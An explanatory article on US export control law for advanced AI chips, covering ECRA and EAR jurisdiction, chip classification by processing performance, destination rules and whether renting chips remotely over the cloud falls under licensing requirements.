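# US export control law on AI chips and whether it reaches remote use

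## Why is renting a chip a different legal question from shipping one?

The US government uses export controls to decide which goods, software and know-how may leave the country, and who abroad may have them afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles most of the controls on civilian products with possible military uses (dual-use goods). Since 2022 BIS has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, which developers use by the thousand to train and run large models. A company that cannot buy these chips may still be able to rent time on them over the internet from an operator in a third country. Export law is poorly suited to this arrangement because the chips stay where they are.

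BIS gave the opinion in January 2009 that renting out a chip fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 now reaches much of the business indirectly, by requiring a licence for the chips that go into overseas data centres with large Chinese customers. A bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and was still awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

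### From statute to licence

Congress granted the power to control exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which sets out the purposes of export controls and what the executive branch may do to enforce them. BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which predate the Act and which BIS amends several times a year.

Jurisdiction is the first question under the EAR, and BIS sets its limits in Part 734, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. With some exceptions, such as published information, the rules cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and certain products made abroad with specified American technology or equipment. That last group matters for chips because it lets BIS regulate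 a processor that never passed through the United States.

Everything within these limits is "subject to the EAR", which means that the regulations cover it, not that exporting it is prohibited. An office chair in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but its maker can ship it to most of the world without a license.

Whether a shipment needs permission depends first on the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR where BIS catalogues sensitive items. BIS explains in Part 772, *Definitions of Terms*, that the list has ten categories, each with the same five groups, lettered A to E. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which begins with the category and the group. Advanced AI chips are in ECCN 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment, assemblies and components. Computers that contain those chips are in 4A090, where 4 stands for computers. The other four groups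 are testing and production equipment, materials, software, and technology, and there is no group for services.

A licence is BIS's authorisation for an export or other regulated activity. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item together with its destination, recipient or intended use, so an entry on the list is not enough by itself to require one. End-use and end-user controls are restrictions based on the intended use or the recipient, and they can apply even to a shipment to a friendly country. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let an exporter proceed without applying for a licence if it meets the stated conditions.

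### What counts as an item, and what counts as an export

Congress defined "item", the law's central term, as "a commodity, software, or technology" in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for ECRA. BIS defines a commodity as any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a chip's design files or the recipe for a manufacturing step. A chip is plainly a commodity, but an hour of computation on that chip is hard to place in any of the three categories and is ordinarily called a service.

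The law then applies to certain things people do with items. Exporting means sending an item out of the United States, physically or electronically. Reexporting means sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within a single foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. For example, a Malaysian university that sells its servers to an arms maker in Malaysia makes an in-country transfer and may need a US licence to do so.

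The law also recognizes a "deemed export," which takes place when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there. If an engineer from abroad studies controlled design files in a California office, the law treats this as an export to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, even though the files never left the building. The concept covers only knowledge, so it offers little precedent for controlling remote use. BIS applies it to technology and source code but not even to object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine executes. Letting a foreign person run calculations on a chip is therefore not a deemed export unless the work reveals how the chip or its software is made.

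### What a renter gets

When a customer rents AI chips, the chips stay where they are. The operator owns the servers and keeps them in a data centre. A customer in another country opens an account, and the operator assigns it a number of machines. The customer uploads its data and training program, runs the job on those machines, and downloads the result, which may be the file of numerical weights that makes up a trained model. When the contract ends, the operator rents the machines to somebody else. Some of the transferred files may themselves be controlled software or technology, but that question is separate from the one about the chips.

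Renting a chip remotely is one form of cloud computing. The standard vocabulary comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (2011), by Peter Mell and Timothy Grance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources and divides it into three service models. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processors, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including its own operating system. The customer does not manage or control the underlying hardware, according to the NIST wording reproduced in Service Architecture's *Cloud Computing Definition*. In platform as a service, the provider supplies a ready-made environment where the customer runs applications it has written. In software as a service, the customer uses the provider's own application,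 such as Microsoft 365, and can change little beyond its settings. The customer has less control in each successive model, according to Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-145*.

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the form of cloud computing that matters most for chip controls, because the customer decides what the machines compute. A firm that rents several thousand processors this way can train its own model, much as it could on processors it had bought. A firm that types questions into another company's chatbot also uses remote chips, but it gets answers from a finished product and doesn't control what the chips compute. Export lawyers treat that case mostly as a question about software.

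Even an IaaS customer gets less than a chip buyer does. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) judges rented computing more than sufficient for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis, but notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still require physical chips. The argument that renting and buying are equivalent is strong for model training and weaker for some military uses. Cloud operators can also monitor what their customers run, though they generally say they do not.

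### One company, three arrangements

Suppose that an invented Shanghai company, Eastlake, wants the use of 500 servers, each holding eight advanced AI chips.

In the first version, the buyer orders the servers for its own building in Shanghai. They travel to China from the United States or from a factory in another country, and the law applies to that shipment. The item and its destination are enough to tell the seller that it may need a licence, and it has to settle whether it does before the servers leave.

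In the second version, Eastlake's subsidiary in Malaysia orders the same servers for a data hall near Kuala Lumpur. Somebody still ships hardware, so there is still an export or a reexport. (If the subsidiary bought from a Malaysian dealer's stock, there would be an in-country transfer.) The destination is no longer China, but advanced AI chips also need a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. Moving the delivery address to Malaysia therefore does not free Eastlake from the controls. The headquarters requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes.

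In the third version, an independent Malaysian operator with no Chinese owner acquires the 500 servers and rents them to Eastlake. The seller's delivery to the operator is an export or reexport to a Malaysian company. Eastlake's engineers log in from Shanghai later, perhaps months or years later. Nobody ships anything at that point, and the servers keep the same owner and address. BIS formerly held that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, so if the delivery to the operator had been lawful, Eastlake could use servers over the network that it could not lawfully have had delivered.

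Chinese companies have used this third arrangement on a large scale. Tan cites a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese operator $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 Nvidia chips. Both rentals were legal under the rules in force in May 2026, when Tan was writing. How much they matter is debatable. Tan reckons that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, though the Tencent deal covered more than six times as many chips.

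In its November 2026 rule, BIS returned to the first of the two moments. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" for AI, as an executive order now directs.) In Eastlake's case, the seller would need a licence to supply the Malaysian operator if it knew who the tenant would be. It would now probably need one anyway, because in the same rule BIS added Malaysia to the destinations that require a licence for these chips, citing the risk that goods sent there end up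 elsewhere.

The case is harder when an operator takes delivery honestly, for local customers, and signs Eastlake a year later. BIS still requires the data centre's owner or operator, or any other party "making the transfer", to get a licence. The servers haven't moved since delivery, so this part of the rule appears to rest on the idea of an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user without any movement. It is much less obvious that a remote tenant is the end user of a chip than that a buyer is. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as materially narrowing BIS's earlier position but not, on its face, entirely overturning it.

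### Controlling a thing and controlling a service

The case for treating all three versions alike is that the location of the servers should hardly matter if the worry is what Eastlake can compute. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced a separate bill on cloud providers in June 2026, complained that adversaries were getting around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", as IANS reported in *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

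A licence has to attach to an event. For goods, that event is a delivery, which has a date, a sender and a recipient, so BIS can ask questions beforehand. A rental has no such moment, since it may start within minutes, grow or shrink from week to week, and run in the same building as dozens of other customers' work. To control rentals directly, a regulator would have to license a continuing relationship between an operator and its client. To control them through the chip, BIS must find an export, reexport or in-country transfer in the hardware's history and ask then about future customers.

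The indirect method works only where such an event exists. If Eastlake had rented its 500 servers from a data centre in Virginia, the chips might never have left the country. Tan observes that a sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even when that company has a foreign parent. RASA uses the direct method. It would let BIS regulate remote access to items alongside export, reexport and transfer, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Eastlake's use of the chips could then itself need a licence.

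## What powers does the Export Control Reform Act give BIS?

BIS can require a licence only where Congress has authorised it to, and almost all of its power over commercial chips comes from ECRA. The Act became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation bill and is codified in sections 4801 to 4852 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Its first subchapter, on export controls, governs chips. The others cover foreign boycotts and the senior posts at BIS.

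Congress has amended the Act only lightly since then. In December 2022 it widened a power over Americans' activities, and in August 2025 it passed the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which requires the Commerce Department to report to two committees every year on certain licence applications and end-use checks. The law put no new duties on exporters, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. Lawmakers fast-tracked a package of export control bills in early December 2026, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but those bills were not yet law.

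### The events that the Act regulates

ECRA's controls mostly apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, so the definitions of those terms in section 4801 largely determine the reach of BIS's authority. Both an export and a reexport "includes" shipping or transmitting an item "in any manner". A reexport also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States. An in-country transfer "means" a "change in the end-use or end user" of an item within the same foreign country.

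Lawyers usually read "includes" as leaving a definition open and "means" as closing it. The Act defines "export" with "includes" and "in-country transfer" with "means", so BIS may have some room to argue that an act Congress did not mention is an export, but less room to expand the definition of in-country transfer.

The definition of an in-country transfer is also loose, because Congress defined neither "end-use" nor "end user". If Eastlake, the invented Shanghai company, rents servers already in a Malaysian data centre, the Act leaves open whether Eastlake has become their "end user". But the change in end-use or end user must happen within a foreign country, so a new tenant in a Virginia data centre cannot bring about an in-country transfer.

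### The purposes Congress set

Under the Act's statement of policy, in section 4811, the United States is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary to keep other countries from making military gains that would harm US security, or to advance foreign policy and meet international obligations. Of the more specific purposes listed next, the ones that best fit AI chips are keeping items out of military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies, and preserving American military superiority.

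Other paragraphs, by contrast, give reasons to limit controls. Congress declared that national security depends on American leadership in science and manufacturing, that this leadership requires American firms to be competitive in world markets, and that the government must keep checking whether its controls are doing damage. It also noted that unilateral US controls are generally less effective on items widely available elsewhere.

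The last paragraph allows the Act's authority to be used "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement. Read literally, that requirement would be hard to meet, since a rule that closes a large market to American chipmakers does not obviously further their competitiveness. The requirement probably has little effect, because Congress also removed the usual way for an exporter to ask a court to apply it.

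### From the President to BIS

In section 4812, Congress directed the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items within US jurisdiction, whether by US or foreign persons. Congress did not define that jurisdiction, and BIS has set its limits in Part 734 of its regulations.

The President must impose these controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". Congress gave purchase orders, arrangements between affiliated companies and joint ventures as examples. This language makes the type of contract irrelevant when there is an export, reexport or in-country transfer, but a contract for rented computing does not by itself trigger the controls. BIS can control servers that leave the country under a lease as readily as servers that leave under a sale. If the servers are already in place and the customer leases time on them, BIS still has to identify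 an export, reexport or in-country transfer.

Congress expected the President to delegate work under the Act. Section 4814 names the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence as the officials the President should rely on. Section 4813 gives the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the other departments, sixteen tasks to perform on the President's behalf. BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, carries them out.

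Under the Act, BIS's main task is to require licences for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of controlled items. The Secretary of Commerce also keeps a list of those items and a second list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy. The Secretary can restrict shipments to any person, or for any use, on the second list. This power is the statutory basis for controls that depend on the customer or the purpose, including those that BIS applies to AI chips.

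When BIS grants a licence, it can attach "conditions or restrictions" that bind US and foreign persons, and it can later suspend or revoke the licence. Conditions let BIS influence what happens to hardware after delivery. For instance, a licence to send servers to Kuala Lumpur could forbid the operator to rent them to companies with a Chinese parent. BIS cannot use this power over an operator whose chips arrived without a licence. BIS may not charge for applications, and under section 4815 it must tell applicants why it has refused them. Congress also set a non-binding goal of making most decisions within about 30 days.

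Several of the other tasks bear on remote use:

- BIS can tell a company by individual notice that it needs a licence to export. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. It lets BIS restrict a sale at once, without first amending its regulations.
- BIS can demand information from US and foreign persons where it needs the information to carry out the Act. It might use this power to ask a data-centre operator who its customers are, even if it could not forbid the operator to serve them.
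- BIS can take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" that no other law prohibits.

The last of these powers is broadly worded, but it is a power to carry out the subchapter, which is mostly about items that someone exports, reexports or transfers. A lawyer could plausibly use it to defend a reporting duty or an anti-evasion measure. A licence requirement for a pure service would be much harder to defend on this basis.

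BIS may not use ECRA to control things that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main US sanctions law, protects from regulation, such as publications and other informational materials.

### Penalties, and liability for later users

Section 4819 makes it unlawful to violate the Act, the EAR or a licence, or to cause, assist, attempt or conspire in a violation. Someone who does so wilfully faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness. The statutory maximum for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed figure to $374,474 by 15 January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. For large chip sales, the value of the transaction determines the maximum, so an unlawful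 shipment worth $100 million exposes the seller to a penalty of up to $200 million. BIS can also revoke licences and bar the offender from exporting.

One offence applies to more than the person who ships an item. Nobody may buy, store, use, lend, finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it, even if the item does not move again. If a smuggler had brought Eastlake's 500 servers into Malaysia, an operator who knew this would commit an offence by keeping them running, and a tenant who knew it would arguably commit one by "using" them from Shanghai. But the offence depends on another violation, so the tenant would not commit it if every chip in the building had arrived lawfully and no later use or transfer broke a rule.

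A statement to the Commerce Department about a licence remains in effect after the licence is issued, and the person who made it must report any material change of fact or intention immediately and in writing. An operator that obtained a licence by promising to serve Malaysian banks could not sign up Eastlake a year later without reporting the change.

### What Americans do

Congress gave the President a separate power over the "activities" of US persons, wherever they are, even when no item is involved. Under section 4812, it covers activities relating to specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The 2018 text mentioned only foreign military intelligence services, and the 2022 amendment extended the power to cover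 armed forces and security services generally.

Section 4813 requires a US person to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer the listed weapons and related items, even items that ECRA does not otherwise control. The requirement also covers other activities that may support the design, production, use or maintenance of those items, and "the performance of services" relating to them. The Commerce Department can notify US persons, individually or by regulation, that a particular activity needs a licence. It must refuse a licence for any activity that would make a material contribution to one of the listed weapons.

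So an American cloud company that rented processors to a foreign missile design bureau would need a licence for the rental itself, wherever the processors were and however they got there. Congress included "services" in this provision but not in its definitions of "item", "export" and "in-country transfer", so anyone who argues that those definitions already cover services has to explain the omission.

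The list of weapons in section 4813 ends with maritime nuclear projects and does not include military, security or intelligence services, so the mandatory licence and the mandatory refusal do not plainly extend to them. To control support for a foreign army, BIS must rely on the general instruction in section 4812 to "regulate" the activities of US persons. That is probably enough, but it leaves BIS to decide what needs a licence.

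This power does not reach most commercial rentals, for two reasons. First, it depends on what the activity supports, and renting chips to an ordinary technology company that trains a language model supports neither a listed weapon nor a foreign security service. Second, it binds only US persons. For export control purposes, section 4801 defines these as American citizens and nationals, permanent residents and some other protected residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. A subsidiary that an American cloud company incorporates in Malaysia is not a US person, although an American engineer who works there is. By contrast, the Act's boycott provisions count a foreign subsidiary as a US person if its American parent controls it in fact.

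BIS's power over items binds everyone in the world, but only when one of three events takes place. Its power over activities covers almost any kind of help, but only when Americans provide it to a short list of recipients. If an independent Malaysian operator with no American staff rents lawfully delivered servers to Eastlake for commercial work, the power over activities does not apply, and the power over items applies only if a new tenant counts as a change of end use or end user.

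### Emerging and foundational technologies

The Act also requires several departments to maintain a standing process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing lists of critical technologies do not cover. This requirement is in section 4817, which export lawyers usually call section 1758, its number in the original Act. The departments must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would slow its spread. The process must include a public notice and comment period.

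Once the departments have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must establish "appropriate controls" on it. At a minimum, it must require a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, and China is one of them. Congress also allowed interim controls before a detailed regulation, and gave the example of a notice informing a person that an export needs a licence. But the text provides for interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to" the process, so the department apparently cannot impose them before the identification.

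The power in section 4817 depends less on physical movement than ordinary controls on goods do, because technology is information and someone can export it by explaining it to a foreign colleague. It still applies only to an export, reexport or in-country transfer of technology. Computing time fits this power no better than it fits the deemed export concept, because a customer who rents time on a chip does not normally learn how the chip is made. Whether a trained AI model could itself fall under section 4817 is a separate question.

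Congress also did not oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for much ordinary commerce. This includes an American company's sale of a finished product and associated technology that it generally makes available to customers. It also includes a transfer of equipment and the know-how to operate it, as long as the foreign recipient could not use the equipment to produce critical technologies.

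### Rulemaking outside the Administrative Procedure Act

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) when they make rules. They publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the main objections, and anyone harmed by the final rule can ask a court to set it aside as unlawful or unreasonable. In section 4821, Congress exempted functions exercised under ECRA's export control subchapter from nearly all of the APA, including its provisions on rulemaking and judicial review.

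The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a rule and enforce it the same week. It filed its rule on remote access for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS invited comments for 60 days after publication, when companies already had to comply with the rule.

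The previous statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, contained the same exemption. But its section *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, in the U.S. Code, also stated Congress's intent that BIS's predecessors issue controls in draft, with a "meaningful opportunity for public comment", as far as practicable. Section 4821 has no such passage. It requires the President to notify one committee in each chamber before amending the EAR and to explain the change, but it doesn't require any notice to the public. The comment period in section 4817 still applies because Congress wrote it into that section.

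Companies that BIS wants to fine have better protection, because BIS can impose a civil penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing on the record under the APA's hearing rules. Section 4819 restores only those APA provisions for export penalties, not the chapter on judicial review. The exemptions in section 4821 do not include the Freedom of Information Act, but that helps outsiders little, because section 4820 keeps licence applications and BIS's advisory opinions confidential unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

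A company can still bring a constitutional claim in court, or argue that an official acted ultra vires, meaning outside any power Congress had granted. Changji Esquel, a textile company with a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, sued after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American items. The Department had concluded that the company used forced labour, which the company denied. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the company alleged breaches of ECRA, the APA and the Due Process Clause, and sought a preliminary injunction on the ultra vires theory. The trial court denied the injunction because the claim was unlikely to succeed, and the appeals court affirmed, according to Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022).

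The case concerned one company's listing rather than the scope of a rule, so it does not settle how a court would treat a claim that BIS had regulated something outside the authority Congress gave it. It does show that challenges to BIS are hard to win, because a challenger must prove that the agency plainly exceeded its power, while an ordinary APA plaintiff could win by showing that the agency misread its statute. Moloney (2025), in a law review comment on the Entity List, accepts that listings protect national security but criticises their thin explanations, long delays and limited judicial review. He proposes that officials give listed parties factual reasons and cite the parts of ECRA they rely on.

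### The emergency substitute

ECRA has no expiry date, unlike the 1979 Act, which lapsed several times, the last in 2001. Each time, the President declared a national emergency and used IEEPA, a 1977 statute on economic measures against foreign threats, to keep the EAR in force. Violations then carried IEEPA's penalties. An old Stanford University notice, *Export Controls*, gives the civil maximum as $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Congress ended this arrangement in 2018 by repealing most of the 1979 Act and adopting the regulations that presidents had kept in force under IEEPA. IEEPA remains available, and Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, still count it among the laws by which the United States restricts exports.

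### The powers compared

| Power | What triggers it | Must an item move or change use? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for controlled items (4812, 4813) | An export, reexport or in-country transfer, by anyone | Yes |
| Restrictions on listed persons and end uses (4813) | The same events, where the recipient or purpose is on the list | Yes |
| Licence conditions (4813) | BIS grants a licence | Yes, to create the need for a licence; the conditions can bind afterwards |
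| Individual notices (4813) | BIS tells a company that it needs a licence to export | Yes |
| Activities of US persons (4812, 4813) | A US person's activity relates to a listed weapon or a foreign military, security or intelligence service | No |
| Emerging and foundational technologies (4817) | Departments identify a technology, and someone then exports, reexports or transfers it | Yes, though releasing information is enough |
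| Ban on dealing in tainted items (4819) | Someone uses, stores or services an item while knowing of a past or coming violation | No, but there must be a violation connected with the item |
| Demands for information (4813, 4820) | BIS needs the information to carry out or enforce the Act | No |
| Other necessary action (4813) | The action is necessary to carry out the subchapter | Not expressly, but the Act's other limits still apply |

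## When does an AI chip need a licence?

A company shipping AI chips must determine whether the EAR cover them, how the Commerce Control List classifies them, where they are going, who will receive them, and whether a licence exception applies. If the EAR do not cover the chips, the company can stop after the first step. For foreign-made chips, the first two steps overlap because the main rule that brings them under US law applies only to chips above certain performance thresholds.

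### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its AI processors in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. A finished chip can go from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. Because it was made abroad, it does not clearly count as a US-origin item. BIS regulates such chips through a foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to foreign goods made with particular American technology, software or equipment.

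BIS has several of these rules, including ones aimed at Iran and at chipmaking machines. The one for AI chips is section 734.9(h). To be covered, a product must be an advanced AI chip, a computer containing such chips or the technology for making either, and its production must depend on American technology or software in one of two ways. It may be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as certain chip design tools. Or it may be made in a factory abroad that is, or has a "major component" that is, the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. A single essential machine can be a major component, so a factory in Taiwan can meet this condition through the equipment that etches its wafers. Because chipmakers in many countries use American equipment, this condition probably excludes few of the advanced chips made outside China.

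The rule also has a destination condition, which is almost always met because the exporter needs only "knowledge" that the chip is going to "any location worldwide". In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS introduced this worldwide reach in January 2025 and kept it in November 2026, when it repealed most of the rule that had brought it in. Morrison Foerster call that combination a major development. As a result, a chip delivered to Japan without a licence stays subject to the EAR, and BIS can require a licence if the chip's use or user changes later.

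The designer's nationality does not affect whether a chip is subject to the EAR. If a Chinese company designs an AI processor and hires a Taiwanese factory to make it, the rules apply to that chip on the same terms as to Nvidia's.

The EAR also cover foreign-made products if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of their value. Under this de minimis rule, the limit is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for the countries under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran. If a German firm builds a $400,000 server with $80,000 of controlled American components, the share is 20 per cent. Under this rule, the EAR would cover the server if the firm sent it to Iran, but not if it sent it to China.

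For AI hardware, the de minimis rule matters less than the direct product rule. The de minimis rule counts only US-origin content, so a processor from a Taiwanese factory probably does not count, even if it is the most valuable part of the server. The direct product rule has no minimum share of US content. BIS also disregards the de minimis limits when it applies its new control on data centres with Chinese customers.

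### Measuring the chip

BIS decides whether a processor belongs in ECCN 3A090 mainly by arithmetic. The central quantity is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to these operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. Manufacturers usually count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the figure on a data sheet normally already equals 2 × MacTOPS, and the exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length.

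Many chips work about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. In BIS's example, a chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, shows how the calculation works. Nvidia's data sheet lists a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM version. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion.

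TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

This is more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip falls into the stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, on TPP alone.

The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes all the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with non-planar transistors. The H100 has one such die of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

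| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Without the density test, a manufacturer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by selling the same computing power in smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958 but the same density of 19.4, so all four would still fall under 3A090.a. If it cut the design into ten, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,583 and fall outside both parts of the entry. The buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips, which would cost money and slow the work.

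A designer could instead lower the density by spreading the circuits over more silicon, but that soon becomes impractical. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic to bring its density below 1.6, nearly twice the area of the H100.

BIS adopted this test after an earlier one proved easy to design around. The first version of the entry, from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the computing power, and lawfully sold them in China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with the present .a and .b.

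A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is outside both .a and .b unless its TPP is at least 4,800. An ordinary gaming card is therefore not covered, even if its performance density is high, but the most powerful gaming cards are.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. Entry 3A090.c covers memory that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. It does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the combined product's dominant function is processing, so an exporter of H100s does not have to classify their memory separately.

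Computers containing a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds are usually classified under 4A090, but many servers also have encryption functions that place them in another entry. To apply the chip controls to those servers as well, BIS added paragraphs ending in .z to nine other entries in 2023, covering products that contain such a chip.

Exporters normally classify their own goods. That worked badly for contract chipmakers, which often had to rely on a customer's description of what a design could do. Since January 2025, BIS has required them and the companies that package chips to presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip in 3A090.a. A manufacturer can rebut the presumption with a data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. An attestation that the chip has fewer than 30 billion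 transistors also rebuts it, if it comes from an approved packaging company or from a manufacturer that packages the chip itself outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule left fewer of these options for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence.

### Where the chip is going

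BIS has changed the destination rules for AI chips more often than the thresholds. In October 2022 it required a licence to send AI chips to China. From November 2023 it extended the requirement to all of Country Groups D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under arms embargoes).

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. It sorted countries into tiers, with easier terms for close allies, and created licence exceptions. It also put the numerical weights of some advanced AI models on the control list for the first time, under ECCN 4E091. Chip companies and several allied governments objected. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

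However, BIS did not repeal the text of the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted in mid-2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. That June, the text of section 742.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, required a licence to export a 3A090.a chip to "any destination worldwide" (*Regional stability*). In practice, BIS was enforcing only the requirements that had existed before the rule.

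That mismatch lasted eighteen months. In July 2026 BIS eased the requirements for the United Arab Emirates, and on 19 November 2026 it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. The rule that rescinded it also restored the licence requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose those five countries because it considers the risk of diversion to other buyers there unacceptable. The requirement also covers transfers within each of the five. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

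The five-country rule does not require a licence if the chips are intended for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Kuala Lumpur without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. The exclusion gives American operators a commercial advantage, but BIS can also defend it as a security measure, because the agency has more power over a company with its headquarters and assets in the United States. The exclusion lifts only the five-country requirement, so the separate control on data centres still applies if the American company plans to supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese customers.

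BIS also warned governments against tolerating evasion of the rule. The consequences it may consider include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a less favourable place in the US export control system.

The lesser categories have narrower destination rules. In the June 2026 text, a 3A090.b chip needed a licence for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they were also in Groups A:5 or A:6, which contain closer partners of the United States. High-bandwidth memory needed a licence only for Macau and Group D:5. BIS placed the five-country requirement in the paragraph that then governed .a chips, so it probably does not apply to .b chips.

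The destination requirements in section 742.6 do not apply to deemed exports, but another part of the EAR might still require a licence for them.

### Who will receive it

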